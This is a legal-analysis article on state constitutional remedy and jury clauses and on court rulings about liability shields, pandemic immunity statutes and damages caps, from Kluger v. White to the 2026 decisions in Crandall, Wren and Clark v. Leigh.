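Forty states now have such a clause, and 35 of them expressly promise a remedy, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Enforcing State Constitutions Through Constitutional Torts* (2026). Most use a short form like Utah's, which says that courts shall be open and that anyone injured in "person, property, or reputation" shall have "remedy by due course of law". Eleven follow Coke more closely and promise justice freely, fully and without delay. Florida's clause omits the word "remedy" but opens the courts to everyone "for redress of any injury".

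The wording of a state's remedy clause predicts very little about whether its courts will uphold a shield law. Louisiana's constitution promises an "adequate" remedy, yet its supreme court has held that the legislature may restrict claims and create immunities. Indiana and Utah have nearly identical clauses, and both states passed laws that barred suits over older products. Indiana's supreme court applied that state's law in favor of Piper Aircraft in 1981. Four years later, Utah's supreme court struck down the Utah law in a suit against Beech Aircraft.

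Courts rarely used these clauses against limits on injury suits until the twentieth century. *Mattson v. Astoria* (1901) concerned a city that had abolished every remedy for people injured by its defective streets. The Oregon Supreme Court held that a legislature may change a remedy, and perhaps substitute a new one, but "cannot deny a remedy entirely". Most modern tests are meant to determine how much change amounts to denial.

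### Florida: a substitute or an overpowering necessity

Clara Kluger's son was driving her car when it collided with another, whose driver was allegedly at fault. She put the damage at $774.95, but the car was worth only $250, the most she could recover under the usual rule. A new Florida no-fault insurance law had abolished most suits over damage to cars. An owner without property damage insurance could still sue, but only over a loss of more than $550. Kluger had declined the insurance and her loss was too small, so she could not recover from anyone.

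The Florida Supreme Court struck down that part of the law by 4 votes to 3 in *Kluger v. White* (1973). The court's rule protects any right to sue that is part of the state's common law or that a statute created before Florida adopted its Declaration of Rights. The legislature may abolish such a right only if it provides a reasonable alternative or shows an "overpowering public necessity" that it cannot meet any other way.

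The majority explained why several older laws would have passed. Workers' compensation gave injured employees an alternative. Florida had also abolished suits for breach of a promise to marry and for alienation of affections (luring away someone's spouse) without a substitute, but people had been using those suits for extortion and blackmail. A third law had prevented passengers from suing a driver for ordinary negligence. The court thought the test did not apply to this law because it had "merely changed the degree of negligence" a passenger must prove and had not abolished the right to sue. A shield that requires victims to prove gross negligence might escape the test for the same reason, which would give legislatures a lot of freedom to limit suits.

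Justice Boyd argued in dissent that Kluger had in effect chosen to insure herself when she turned down the coverage. The majority conceded that the issues would have been different if the legislature had required the insurance. In *Overland Const. Co., Inc. v. Sirmons* (1979), the Florida Supreme Court called *Kluger* the "polestar decision" on the clause and struck down a 12-year limit on suits against builders.

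### Texas: weighing the loss against the purpose

Texas courts ask whether a statute restricts a well-established common-law claim and, if so, whether the restriction is unreasonable or arbitrary when weighed against the statute's purpose. In *Lucas v. United States* (1988), the Texas Supreme Court applied this test to a $500,000 cap that reduced a paralyzed child's damages for medical malpractice. The legislature had hoped the cap would lower malpractice insurance premiums. The majority thought it arbitrary to limit the most severely injured patients' damages in an experiment that might not lower premiums.

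Phillips dissented, complaining that the court was balancing important interests "without any standards for evaluating the relative importance of those interests", which left the justices to rely mostly on their own preferences. One of his colleagues had found the cap reasonable, and the others had not. The criticism is fair, because the test does not specify how much a lower insurance premium is worth or how sure the legislature must be of getting it. Texas voters settled this dispute in 2003 by amending the state constitution to allow caps on noneconomic damages, but the test still applies to other kinds of limit.

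### Utah: the same test, applied less strictly

Alan Berry died in the crash of an airplane that was about 23 years old. Utah law barred any suit over a defective product more than six years after its first purchase or ten years after its manufacture, so the deadline for suing Beech Aircraft had passed long before the accident. In *Berry by and Through Berry v. Beech Aircraft* (1985), the Utah Supreme Court set out a two-step test for laws that abolish a claim. Such a law is valid if it gives injured people an alternative remedy of substantially equal value. If it does not, it is valid only if there is a "clear social or economic evil" to eliminate and abolishing the claim is not an arbitrary or unreasonable way to do so.

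The product statute offered no alternative remedy, and the court concluded that it would not achieve its aim of cheaper liability insurance. Insurers set premiums using national data, so one state's law would hardly affect premiums. In an insurance industry study, only 2.6 percent of the products in liability cases had been bought more than six years before the injury. The Utah Manufacturers' Association drafted and sponsored the statute, but only one of its roughly 500 members reported a product liability claim in an informal survey. The law also treated toasters and road graders alike, and it protected even a manufacturer that deliberately failed to warn of a known danger.

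Utah's clause also protects existing claims sooner than the US Constitution does. The *Berry* court said that a claim vests when the injury occurs, before any final judgment.

Utah still uses the test but now applies it much more deferentially. Tiffany Bingham had two operations in 2010 and remained ill for years. In 2017 a new doctor found damage from the operations, and she lost a kidney. Utah bars malpractice suits four years after the alleged error, even if the patient could not have discovered it. In the Utah Supreme Court's *Bingham v. Gourley* (2024), the doctors accepted that the law abolished her claim and gave her nothing in return, so the case depended on the test's second step.

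Bingham pointed to a 1976 legislative report that had reached "no final conclusions" about whether high malpractice premiums were justified. The court unanimously ruled against her because the existence of an insurance crisis was "fairly debatable", which was enough under a standard it had adopted in 2004. In *Berry* the justices had examined the insurance data. The same inquiry might well have helped Bingham, but the court said that checking whether the legislature's findings were "perfectly correct" was no longer its job.

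### States where the clause does not bind the legislature

Some courts read the clause more narrowly. Missouri's supreme court struck down a law that made patients take malpractice claims to a review board before suing, because the law delayed access to the courts. But in 1992 the court upheld a cap on malpractice damages. Other courts apply the clause only to people injured before the law changed.

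In a substantial number of states, the remedy clause does not limit what the legislature can enact. North Carolina's supreme court held in 1983 that the constitution guarantees only remedies the law recognizes, and that the legislature decides which those are. Idaho's supreme court has said that the clause "merely admonishes the Idaho courts to dispense justice". On this reading, the clause is an instruction to judges, which is close to how Coke and Blackstone understood it.

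Louisiana has better historical evidence for this view than most states. Delegates to its constitutional convention in the 1970s rejected a proposal that no private person or public body "shall be immune from suit and liability". The state's supreme court inferred that the delegates wanted to leave the legislature free to create immunities. In most states, the framers adopted their remedy clauses with little or no recorded debate.

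### Oregon: from fixed rights to a weighing of reasons

Oregon's test has changed within a generation. In *Smothers v. Gresham Transfer* (2001), a worker blamed his respiratory illness on exposure at his job. He could not get workers' compensation because he failed to prove that work was the major cause, yet the compensation law still barred him from suing his employer. The Oregon Supreme Court held that the remedy clause protected every injury claim the common law recognized in 1857, when Oregon adopted its constitution. The legislature could abolish such a claim only if it provided a substitute. Later decisions extended this protection to the full amount of a jury's award, according to the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School.

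A fixed date gives judges less discretion but can produce odd results. Connecticut's supreme court used similar reasoning in 1989, in a suit over dental treatment whose plaintiff had died before trial. The court rejected the challenge to a time limit because, under the law in 1818, when Connecticut adopted its constitution, a negligence claim ended when the person who held it died.

Oregon abandoned the fixed date in *Horton v. OHSU* (2016). Surgeons at a public university hospital were removing a mass from a baby's liver when they accidentally cut the blood vessels supplying it. The child needed a liver transplant and will need lifelong monitoring. The verdict was about $6.07 million in economic damages and $6 million in noneconomic damages, according to Justia's *Horton v. OHSU*, but state law limited recovery to $3 million. The Oregon Supreme Court upheld the limit and overruled *Smothers*,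 reasoning that the framers of 1857 knew the common law would continue to change.

The lawyer Westwood (2016), writing for the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, called this a "landmark opinion" that recognized the legislature's authority to cap damages. That was true of the cap before the court, but *Horton* did not make the clause toothless. It replaced the fixed date with different questions for different kinds of law:

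- If the legislature leaves a duty in place but denies any remedy for breaking it, the law is invalid.
- If it leaves the duty in place and only reduces the remedy, the court weighs how far the law departs from the common law against the legislature's reasons.
- If it abolishes the duty itself, the court asks whether people still need the protection the old claim gave them. Oregon's abolition of suits for alienation of affections passed on this ground.

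The cap in *Horton* had an unusually strong justification. Oregon's constitution makes the state itself immune from suit, so the patient's only common-law claim was against individual employees, who might have been unable to pay. The statute gave patients a solvent defendant in exchange for the limit. The legislature also studied actuarial data before it raised the cap from $200,000, a figure it considered "vastly inadequate". A private industry seeking a shield could not use sovereign immunity to justify it. In *Busch* (2020), the same court struck down a cap that protected private defendants.

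In *Crandall v. State of Oregon*, decided on January 22, 2026, the Oregon Supreme Court considered a statute that made the state and its employees completely immune from claims by anyone with workers' compensation coverage. Joe Crandall worked for a private company that supplied crews to fight a forest fire in 2018. He reported that he could barely see through the darkness, smoke and dust, and a state supervisor told him to drive his bulldozer back down a narrow mountain road. He came upon 20 to 40 workers whom nobody had warned him about, swerved, and rolled about 100 feet into a canyon. Crandall collected workers' compensation through his employer and sued the state and two of its supervisors for up to $2.7 million.

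The court ruled for Crandall by 5 votes to 2. It left the state's own immunity in place but objected to extending it to negligent employees, whom an injured person could have sued at common law. The state argued that workers' compensation was an adequate substitute, but it pays only part of lost wages and nothing for pain, and Crandall already had it. Oregon workers receive those benefits in place of suing their own employer, and they can normally also sue an outsider who injures them. The legislature had taken away the right to sue the outsider and given nothing more in return.

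Justice Garrett, in dissent, thought Crandall had suffered one injury and received one substantial remedy. He argued that because the majority had agreed to treat the compensation law and the immunity statute as if the legislature had passed them together, it made no sense to demand an additional benefit for each new restriction. He also pointed out that few state employees could pay a large judgment, so the lost claim was worth less than it appeared.

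His first argument is serious, because a legislature writing both laws at once could have described compensation as given in exchange for both immunities. But legislatures usually add shields to benefits that already exist, and the majority's answer fits that practice. If existing benefits were enough to justify a new shield, a state could bar suits against any industry whose victims are mostly employees hurt at work, and their employers would pay for the industry's negligence.

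### Can a constitution protect judge-made law?

Legislatures have always revised the common law, and 42 states have provisions under which it applies only until a statute changes it. Judges revise it too. If injured people had a permanent right to the rules from a particular year, a state could not have adopted workers' compensation without a constitutional argument, and some states did need a constitutional amendment to adopt it. Phillips adds that Coke and Blackstone regarded the common law as truth that judges discovered, whereas modern lawyers think judges make it. On the modern view, it is harder to see why legislators should be unable to change rules that judges made.

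Beech Aircraft took the argument further in *Berry*, calling Utah's clause only a "philosophical statement". The court replied that Utah's constitution expressly makes its provisions mandatory unless they say otherwise. If the legislature's choice always prevailed, the clause would have no effect. The court also gave a political reason for protecting injured people, who are "generally isolated in society" and rarely able to organize. An industry can lobby for a shield before the people it will injure know who they are.

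The objection about frozen law is strong against *Smothers*, and Oregon's court accepted it. It is much weaker against *Kluger* or *Berry*, which let a legislature replace any claim with something comparable. Phillips's worry about the lack of standards is harder to answer. Utah's court applied the same test to two time limits and reached opposite results, though the legislature had justified both in much the same way, by citing rising claims and insurance costs. In 2017 one of the court's own justices wrote that *Berry* had "outlived its usefulness".

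Defenders of judicial review can reply that state constitutions are fairly easy to amend, so a state court's ruling is less final than one by the US Supreme Court. Oregon has amended its constitution more than 200 times since 1902, and Texas voters overrode the result in *Lucas*. This offers some reassurance about judges overreaching but helps victims less, because an industry can usually finance an amendment campaign more easily than they can.

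### Placing a state

Predicting how a state will treat a shield starts with the text of its constitution, mainly with any provisions more specific than the remedy clause. Under a separate provision of Utah's constitution, the right to sue over a death "shall never be abrogated", except where the law provides compensation, and the *Berry* court relied on that provision as a second ground. Arizona's constitution gives similar protection to injury claims in general. New York has no remedy clause, so a challenger there needs another argument.

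The next step is to identify the court's current test and the kinds of limit it covers. Florida's test covers laws that abolish a claim but may not cover laws that raise the fault standard, while Oregon's also covers partial reductions in damages. Whether someone else remains liable also matters. Minnesota's supreme court upheld a time limit that protected builders and manufacturers partly because injured people could still sue the landowner. A court may therefore uphold a shield for one company in a chain but strike down one that covers every company in it.

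A state's last three rulings are also worth reading, because its most famous one may be out of date. *Berry* makes Utah look hostile to shields, but challengers lost there in 2004, 2017 and 2024. Oregon's trend runs the other way, with *Horton* upholding a cap and *Busch* and *Crandall* later going against the state's lawmakers. Montana's supreme court reversed itself in 1989, overruling three decisions less than ten years old. Pending cases can matter too. The ACLU of Utah's *Fuja v. Stephens* (2026) describes a petition asking the Utah Supreme Court whether the legislature may protect officials who intentionally break the law, a much less sympathetic group than doctors facing high premiums.

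The last question is what the legislature offered in return. Kansas's supreme court has accepted benefits to the public, such as minimum insurance requirements, as a fair exchange. Oregon's requires a benefit for the people who lose the claim, and after *Crandall* it must be one they did not already have. If the legislature offered no substitute, findings in the statute can matter. Utah's court struck down a time limit on construction claims in 1989 when the legislature had made no findings, and it relied heavily on the findings in Bingham's case. A law that abolished negligence claims against an industry and offered victims nothing would probably survive in North Carolina or Idaho. It would have a reasonable chance in Utah if the legislature had documented a problem, and a poor chance in Florida or Oregon.

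## Two pandemic shields, two outcomes: Arizona and Wisconsin

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Arizona and Wisconsin both protected doctors and hospitals from suits over ordinary carelessness but still allowed suits over the most serious misconduct. Arizona's supreme court struck down the main part of the state's law in September 2025. Seven months later, Wisconsin's supreme court unanimously rejected a challenge to that state's law. The Arizona case turned on a constitutional ban on abolishing injury claims, while the Wisconsin case involved only the right to a jury.

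### The two statutes

In April 2020, Wisconsin's legislature made health care providers immune from civil liability for care they gave or withheld in good faith during the state of emergency and the 60 days after it, unless their conduct was reckless, wanton or intentional. The immunity covered care from March 12 until July 2020, even if the care was unrelated to COVID-19. Judge Colón (2025), in *Savannah Wren v. Columbia St. Mary's Hospital Milwaukee, Inc*, noted that the original bill covered only services that addressed the outbreak, and that an amendment removed this limit.

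Arizona's shield began as an executive order in April 2020. The legislature turned it into a statute with *Senate Bill 1377* (2021) and applied it to care given since March 11, 2020. Under the statute, *Emergency declaration for a public health pandemic*, a patient had to prove gross negligence or willful misconduct by "clear and convincing evidence". This is a higher standard than the usual one in civil cases, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. The statute covered care related to the pandemic, as well as unrelated care if the provider acted in good-faith support of the state's response, for example by postponing elective surgery. It had no end date, so it would have applied again in any later pandemic for which the governor declared an emergency.

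### Robin Roebuck's blood test

Robin Roebuck, who had received two heart transplants, entered the Mayo Clinic in Arizona with COVID-19 in April 2020. His oxygen level was falling, so a cardiologist ordered an arterial blood gas test, which measures the oxygen in blood drawn from an artery in the wrist. The doctors wanted the result partly to decide whether to give him an antibody drug. The next day Roebuck developed compartment syndrome, a dangerous buildup of pressure in the muscles, and needed emergency surgery. He lost some of the strength and use of his right hand and arm.

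Roebuck sued in January 2021, before the shield became law, alleging that the clinic had performed the test negligently. The trial judge applied the shield and dismissed his claim, but allowed him to file a new complaint alleging gross negligence or willful misconduct. He did not file one, and the state court of appeals later ruled in his favor (Cruz, 2023, *Roebuck v. Mayo Clinic*). The Arizona Supreme Court therefore had to decide whether a legislature may bar a claim for ordinary medical negligence.

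The anti-abrogation clause of Arizona's constitution provides that the "right of action to recover damages for injuries shall never be abrogated". In *Roebuck v. Mayo Clinic*, Justice Beene (2025), writing for four of the five participating justices, applied a two-part test. A court first asks whether the clause protects the right at issue. If it does, the court asks whether the statute abolishes the right or only regulates it.

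The clause protects claims that existed in the common law when Arizona became a state in 1912, and claims based on them. The court asks whether someone with the same kind of injury could have recovered from the same type of defendant then. In 2023 it held that suits against bars for injuries caused by overserved customers failed this test. Patients have been able to sue negligent doctors since statehood, so Roebuck's claim passed, and the Mayo Clinic did not argue otherwise.

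On the second part, the legislature may regulate a protected right if it leaves injured people "reasonable alternatives or choices" for bringing the action. The clinic argued that ordinary and gross negligence lie on one continuum, so a patient who can still sue for gross negligence has kept the claim. The court of appeals had answered that they are separate theories of liability. Beene accepted that they might be the same tort but thought the label made no difference. The right at stake was a patient's right to sue a provider for injuries caused by the provider's negligence, so he asked whether patients with such injuries could still recover by suing for gross negligence.

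For many of them it would not, because gross negligence in Arizona requires reckless indifference, which means going ahead when one knows, or should know, that serious harm is highly probable. Ordinary negligence can be a moment of inattention or a lack of skill. Someone injured by a clumsy blood draw could not honestly allege recklessness, so the statute left that person without a claim. Beene also expected recklessness to be rare in a profession as closely regulated as medicine.

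He relied on earlier cases in which the court had refused to accept one kind of claim as a replacement for another. In *Hazine v. Montgomery Elevator* (1993), for example, a 12-year deadline barred a product liability claim by someone injured on an escalator. The plaintiff could still sue for negligence, but the court held that this was not a reasonable alternative because the two kinds of claim protect different interests.

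Arizona's legislature can still make malpractice suits harder to win by restricting which experts can testify, setting deadlines and changing the standard of care. Another part of the same statute presumes that providers acted in good faith if they followed published pandemic guidance, and Beene described it as essentially clarifying that standard. The boundary is difficult because a legislature could define reasonable care so loosely that few patients could prove a breach, which would come close to the result the court had just forbidden. The court guards against this with a rule from an earlier case that a statute may not create "insurmountable hurdles for large and foreseeable classes of victims."

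### Emergency powers, borrowed immunity and the burden of proof

Arizona's attorney general argued that even if the statute abolished a constitutional right, the court should weigh that right against the state's need to respond to an emergency. Other fundamental rights give way when the government has a strong enough reason. Beene refused because he read the words "shall never be abrogated" as a categorical ban. Arizona's rule is stricter in this respect than Florida's, which makes an exception for overpowering public necessity.

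The Arizona Chamber of Commerce argued that providers who treated patients during the emergency were doing the government's work and should share its immunity. The US Supreme Court has extended some federal immunity to contractors for work the government hired them to do. But the Mayo Clinic had no such contract and was not the state's agent, and Arizona has never adopted that doctrine.

The court upheld the heightened burden of proof. Beene reasoned that legislatures may set standards of proof, and that this one could operate without the gross negligence requirement. The legislature had already imposed the same burden in suits over emergency treatment without requiring gross negligence, so it would probably have enacted this part alone. Roebuck could therefore pursue his claim for ordinary negligence, but he would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence.

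### Justice Bolick's dissent

Justice Bolick argued that the court had been misreading the clause for decades. Arizona's constitution lists most individual rights in a Declaration of Rights, but it puts the anti-abrogation clause in an article on labor, alongside provisions on child labor, the eight-hour day and workers' compensation. He cited a 1993 study by law professor Roger Henderson, which concluded that the framers wanted to preserve employees' suits against their employers. The majority did not respond to this history. But adopting the narrower reading would mean overruling many decisions, and Bolick said he was generally content to accept the broader one as precedent.

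He thought the statute was valid even under that reading, because to abrogate a right is to erase it, and patients could still sue for negligence if they met a higher standard. He would have voted to strike down complete immunity or a cap on damages. In his view, the majority had gone beyond protecting the right to sue and had frozen the elements of a particular tort. He warned that without this protection, hospitals and doctors might face very difficult decisions in the next health crisis.

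The weakness in his argument is that a patient hurt by ordinary carelessness could sue under the statute but could not win. Still, he identified a problem in the majority's test. Almost any change to negligence law, including the higher burden of proof that the majority upheld, will defeat some plaintiffs. The majority distinguished laws that make a claim harder to prove from laws that make recovery impossible for a whole class of people. That distinction works for a rule requiring gross negligence, but it will be harder to apply to rules that let only a few plaintiffs win.

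Bolick agreed with the majority about emergency powers. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's dissent from the 1944 decision that upheld the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, in which Jackson warned that such a precedent "lies around like a loaded weapon". Bolick also thought the Chamber's argument was shortsighted, because businesses that claimed the government's immunity might face the constitutional claims that people can bring against the government.

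### Savannah Wren's pregnancy

Savannah Wren was 22, had type 2 diabetes and was expecting her first child in May 2020. Her doctor considered the pregnancy high-risk. According to *Response Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellants Savannah Wren and Calvin Gordon* (Magnuson, Schmit and Voight, 2025), the baby's heart rate was elevated at an appointment on May 14, but Wren's doctor sent her home. About a week later she went to Columbia St. Mary's Hospital in Milwaukee with contractions, and another doctor discharged her. When she returned on May 24, the staff could not find a fetal heartbeat and performed an emergency cesarean section. The baby, Calvin Gordon Jr., did not survive.

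Wren's lawyers planned to call experts who would testify that professional guidelines required delivery by 38 weeks and 6 days, one day after the May 14 appointment. They also argued that nothing in the record suggested the pandemic had affected her treatment. The hospital replied that this did not matter. The *Joint Opening Brief of Defendants-Respondents-Petitioners* (Larson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) argued that the legislature wanted to keep all kinds of medical care available when people were afraid to enter a hospital.

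The trial court dismissed the suit, and the court of appeals revived it in February 2025. Wren had raised several constitutional objections, but the appeals court considered only the state right to a jury trial. At that stage the hospital accepted that the shield affected this right, so the court applied strict scrutiny. It held the statute invalid on its face because the law covered care unrelated to COVID-19 and so was not narrowly tailored to the emergency.

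The hospital changed its position on appeal. It argued in its *Joint Reply Brief* (Columbia St. Mary's, 2025) that the lower court had confused access to the courts with the right to a jury. The Wisconsin Supreme Court (2025) had agreed to review only the jury question.

Chief Justice Karofsky ruled for the hospital on that question in *Wren v. Columbia St. Mary's Hospital Milwaukee, Inc.*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided on April 10, 2026. Wisconsin's constitution keeps the common law in force "until altered or suspended by the legislature," and the legislature had suspended claims like Wren's. The jury clause covers "all cases at law", which the court reads as the kinds of claim that carried a jury right before Wisconsin adopted its constitution. Since Wren no longer had a claim, there was nothing for a jury to decide, and the court did not need to choose a level of scrutiny.

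Wisconsin courts had used the same reasoning to uphold workers' compensation. Wren pointed out that injured workers receive benefits in place of their claims, while she had received nothing. Karofsky answered that the earlier decisions did not depend on those benefits, which do not include a jury trial anyway. She also worried that the appeals court's approach would endanger other immunities, such as those for people who give emergency first aid or open their land for recreation.

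This reasoning makes the jury clause almost useless against a law that abolishes a claim, because abolishing the claim also removes the right to a jury. It is still a sensible reading, since the clause concerns who decides a case and not which cases people may bring. A challenger therefore needs some other provision to protect the claim itself.

### What Wren did not decide

The supreme court sent the case back to the court of appeals to consider any remaining issues, which Wren's lawyers had asked it to do if they lost on the jury question. The court of appeals had not decided Wren's arguments that the shield denied her due process, violated the state constitution's remedy clause and was too vague because it did not define "good faith". The trial court had struck her equal protection argument because her lawyers filed it late, and they did not properly contest that ruling on appeal.

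The court held only that the statute does not violate the jury clause on its face, but a reader could easily miss that limit. In the state bar's magazine, for example, Blinka and Hammer (2026) summarized the court as holding that health care providers "had immunity" under the statute.

The remaining objections do not look strong. Karofsky quoted an earlier Wisconsin decision under which the legislature may "abrogate common law on policy grounds", so it will be difficult to argue that the remedy clause forbids this. Courts usually defer to legislatures on economic legislation, which weakens the federal due process argument. But a ruling on the remedy clause would be much better evidence of Wisconsin's attitude to liability shields than the jury ruling was.

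### Why the results differed

The differences between the statutes do not explain the results. If breadth had decided the cases, Wisconsin's law should have been more vulnerable, because it protected providers even in cases like Wren's that were unrelated to COVID-19, while Roebuck's test was part of his COVID-19 treatment. Wisconsin's shield lasted only about four months, but the state's supreme court did not rely on that. Arizona's applied retroactively, but Roebuck argued too late that this took away a vested right, and the ruling would apply equally to patients injured after the statute passed. The exceptions for serious misconduct were also similar, since Arizona's courts define gross negligence largely as recklessness.

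The constitutional texts explain much more of the difference in outcomes. Arizona's constitution says the legislature may never abolish the right to sue for injuries, while Wisconsin's says the common law lasts only until the legislature changes it. A Wisconsin judge could not easily have reached the Arizona result without finding a limit on the legislature elsewhere in the state's constitution.

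Wisconsin's remedy clause might also limit such shields, but the state supreme court did not consider it. *Roebuck* was about whether the legislature may take away a claim, and *Wren* was about whether doing so violates the right to a jury. An Arizona court could therefore accept all of Karofsky's opinion and still strike down Arizona's statute.

The two courts agreed that raising the fault standard can abolish a claim. Patients in both states could still sue over reckless conduct, yet Karofsky described Wisconsin's law as having "abrogated" Wren's claims, much as Beene described Arizona's. That conclusion made Arizona's law invalid, but in Wisconsin it defeated the plaintiff's argument, because a claim that no longer exists carries no jury right.

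Providers therefore have opposite interests in the two states. The Mayo Clinic needed to show that the statute only regulated negligence claims. If Columbia St. Mary's had shown the same thing in Wisconsin, Wren might still have had a claim to which the jury right attached. In *Kluger*, by contrast, Florida's supreme court treated a raised fault standard as only a change in degree. Whether a lawyer defending a raised fault standard should describe it as regulating negligence claims or abolishing them depends on the state.

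### Pandemic shields in other states

Most appeals court rulings on pandemic shields since 2023 have been about what the shields cover, and the outcomes have depended on how closely the statute requires the care to be connected to the disease.

Indiana's supreme court read the state's shield broadly in March 2026. A patient on a ventilator developed a bedsore and died, and his estate sued more than 80 providers. Justice Goff (2026), in *Waggoner v. Anonymous Health System, Inc.*, held for a unanimous court that the sore arose from treatment for COVID-19, so the providers were immune even if their negligence killed the patient. The immunity applied even though he died several weeks after the state's emergency ended.

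Mississippi's statute protects care "related to a COVID-19 state of emergency" and requires courts to read that protection liberally. James Secrist developed leg weakness in 2021 after recovering from COVID-19, and doctors took about three months to diagnose transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord. He argued that the shield covered only active infections and the emergency response. The Mississippi Supreme Court rejected this reading in *Secrist v. Rush Medical Foundation* (2026), relying partly on his complaint, which said that COVID-19 had caused his condition. The shield still has limits. Mealey's *Split Miss. High Court Reverses Judgment Based On COVID Immunity Statute* reports a 5 to 2 decision reviving a suit over a patient's death that a trial court had ended because of the shield.

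Kentucky's courts have demanded a closer connection between the pandemic and the injury. A 2024 case concerned a nursing home patient who died after staff failed to keep her surgical wound clean. The home blamed pandemic rules that had replaced an in-person examination with a video appointment. The state court of appeals rejected this defense because the wound was already infected by the time of the appointment, and the home's director had testified that COVID-19 rules did not prevent proper care. Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Top Court Clarifies Covid Immunity in Nursing Home Suit* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court has since confirmed that the shield does not cover every injury during the emergency.

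In July 2026, Michigan's court of appeals held providers immune from a suit by a man whom a hospital had refused to test or admit for suspected COVID-19 (State Bar of Michigan, *Griggs-Swanson v. Beaumont Farmington Hills*, 2026).

A state shield cannot block federal claims. Louisiana's courts had used an emergency health law to dismiss a patient's claim for damages under the Americans with Disabilities Act. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision without hearing argument in December 2025, by a vote of 9 to 0 according to SCOTUSblog's *Doe v. Dynamic Physical Therapy, LLC* (2025). The ruling helps patients only if a federal statute gives them a right to sue.

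New York's legislature shielded hospitals and nursing homes in April 2020, narrowed the shield that August and repealed it in April 2021, after an outcry over deaths in nursing homes. The repeal took effect immediately, but the legislature did not say whether it revived claims over care given while the shield was in force, and trial judges disagreed. In *Ruth v. Elderwood at Amherst* (2022), a state appeals court applied the usual presumption that new laws govern only future conduct. It held that the repeal did not revive those claims, so families whose relatives had already been injured did not benefit from it.

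A ruling that a shield is unconstitutional can also affect earlier cases. In *Roebuck v. Mayo Clinic*, a commentary for the Arizona State Law Journal, Jang expects some Arizona patients to try to revive suits that courts dismissed under the statute, although the deadline for suing may have passed for many of them.

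## Damages caps and laws that favor one industry

The pandemic statutes changed what a patient had to prove, whereas a damages cap applies after a victim has sued for ordinary negligence and won. The judge then reduces any award that exceeds the legislature's limit to that amount. State courts have been ruling on caps since the 1970s, mostly in medical malpractice cases, and some of the arguments they have accepted against caps also work against other liability shields.

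A few state constitutions, including those of Arizona, Kentucky and Pennsylvania, forbid the legislature to limit damages for injury or death. Elsewhere, challengers have relied on the right to a jury, the right to a remedy, equal protection, the separation of powers and bans on special legislation, and courts have disagreed about each of these grounds.

### Does a cap override the jury?

Georgia's legislature capped noneconomic damages for malpractice at $350,000 in 2005. After a facelift the next year left Betty Nestlehutt permanently disfigured, a jury awarded her and her husband $1.15 million in noneconomic damages. In *Atlanta Oculoplastic Surgery v. Nestlehutt* (2010), the state's supreme court refused to reduce the award because Georgia's constitution says that the right to trial by jury "shall remain inviolate". Juries were already deciding malpractice claims and setting the full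 damages when Georgia adopted its constitution of 1798, so the court concluded that a cap nullifies a finding the constitution leaves to the jury.

The result of this test depends on the kind of claim and damages. In 2023 the same court upheld a $250,000 limit on most punitive damages because the plaintiff could not show that a jury in 1798 could have awarded the kind of punitive damages she sought.

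Kansas followed in *Hilburn v. Enerpipe* (2019), a case involving much less money. A truck had hit the car Diana Hilburn was riding in, and the jury awarded her about $301,500 in noneconomic damages, about $51,500 over the cap. The Kansas Supreme Court had upheld a cap in 2012 because patients received something in return, such as mandatory insurance for doctors. In *Hilburn* the lead opinion refused to consider such an exchange when deciding whether the cap violated the jury right.

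New Mexico's supreme court took the opposite view in *Siebert v. Okun* (2021). A jury had awarded a patient, Susan Siebert, $2.6 million, but state law limited everything except medical costs and punitive damages to $600,000. The court reasoned that a jury's job is to find the facts, including the size of the loss, and the jury had done that. The legal consequences of those facts were, in its view, a question of law, so the legislature could decide how much of the loss a defendant must pay.

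The fullest reply to this argument is in the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Clark v. Leigh* (2026). Chief Justice Peterson wrote that there would be little reason to celebrate a right to have twelve people "make decisions that a statute then nullifies." He quoted Blackstone's remark that once a jury has established the facts, "the law must of course redress it". Oregon's court had dismissed the same remark in *Horton*, reasoning that Blackstone did not think a jury's findings limited what Parliament could enact. Peterson agreed about Parliament but pointed out that Georgia's legislature, unlike Parliament, must obey a written constitution.

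The historical evidence does not settle the question, because the founders' generation praised juries without discussing caps. In 2016, Oregon's Justice Landau voted to overrule *Lakin v. Senco Products* (1999), which had struck down the state's cap under its jury clause. Four years later he wrote that his vote had been a mistake. He said the court's research had turned up "an absence of evidence that Lakin was right", but no evidence that it was wrong.

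### A $29 million verdict in Georgia

April Clark died in June 2019 after her bowel was perforated during an operation to remove an ovarian cyst. In 2024 a jury awarded her family $29.25 million for the value of her life, $2.5 million for her pain and suffering, and about $1.7 million for medical expenses. The trial judge cut the award for the value of her life to $350,000, reasoning that *Nestlehutt* did not cover wrongful death, and left the other two amounts alone.

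The Supreme Court of Georgia threw out that reduction on June 16, 2026. The doctors had asked it to overrule *Nestlehutt*. Some justices were not certain that the decision was right, but all agreed that it was not clearly wrong and that the only change since 2010, in the court's membership, was not a good enough reason to abandon a precedent.

The rest of the ruling concerned the wording of the cap. The statute treats everyone who sues over one person's injury or death as a single claimant, adds up their noneconomic damages and limits the total to $350,000. In the Clarks' case the total was $31.75 million, including the $2.5 million for pain and suffering that *Nestlehutt* protects. Capping the whole sum would have violated the constitution, so the judge could have capped only part of it, which would have required rewriting the statute.

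The court therefore did not decide whether a legislature may cap damages for wrongful death alone. The question is difficult because the common law generally gave families no claim for a death, and legislatures created one later. *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Cayamcela v. Advocacy Trust LLC*, filed in a companion case, argued that such a cap is valid even under *Nestlehutt*. A family's suit over the death alone, with no claim for the victim's own suffering, would raise the question directly, as would a new statute that capped the two kinds of damages separately. The Clarks could still lose their award, because the trial judge has yet to consider one of the doctors' arguments for a new trial.

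### Oregon's remedy clause and the size of the loss

A garbage truck hit Scott Busch as he crossed a street in downtown Portland with the right of way, and surgeons amputated his leg above the knee. The waste company admitted liability. The jury awarded about $3 million in economic damages and $10.5 million in noneconomic damages, and the trial judge reduced the noneconomic award to $500,000. State law forbade anyone to tell the jurors that the award would be reduced.

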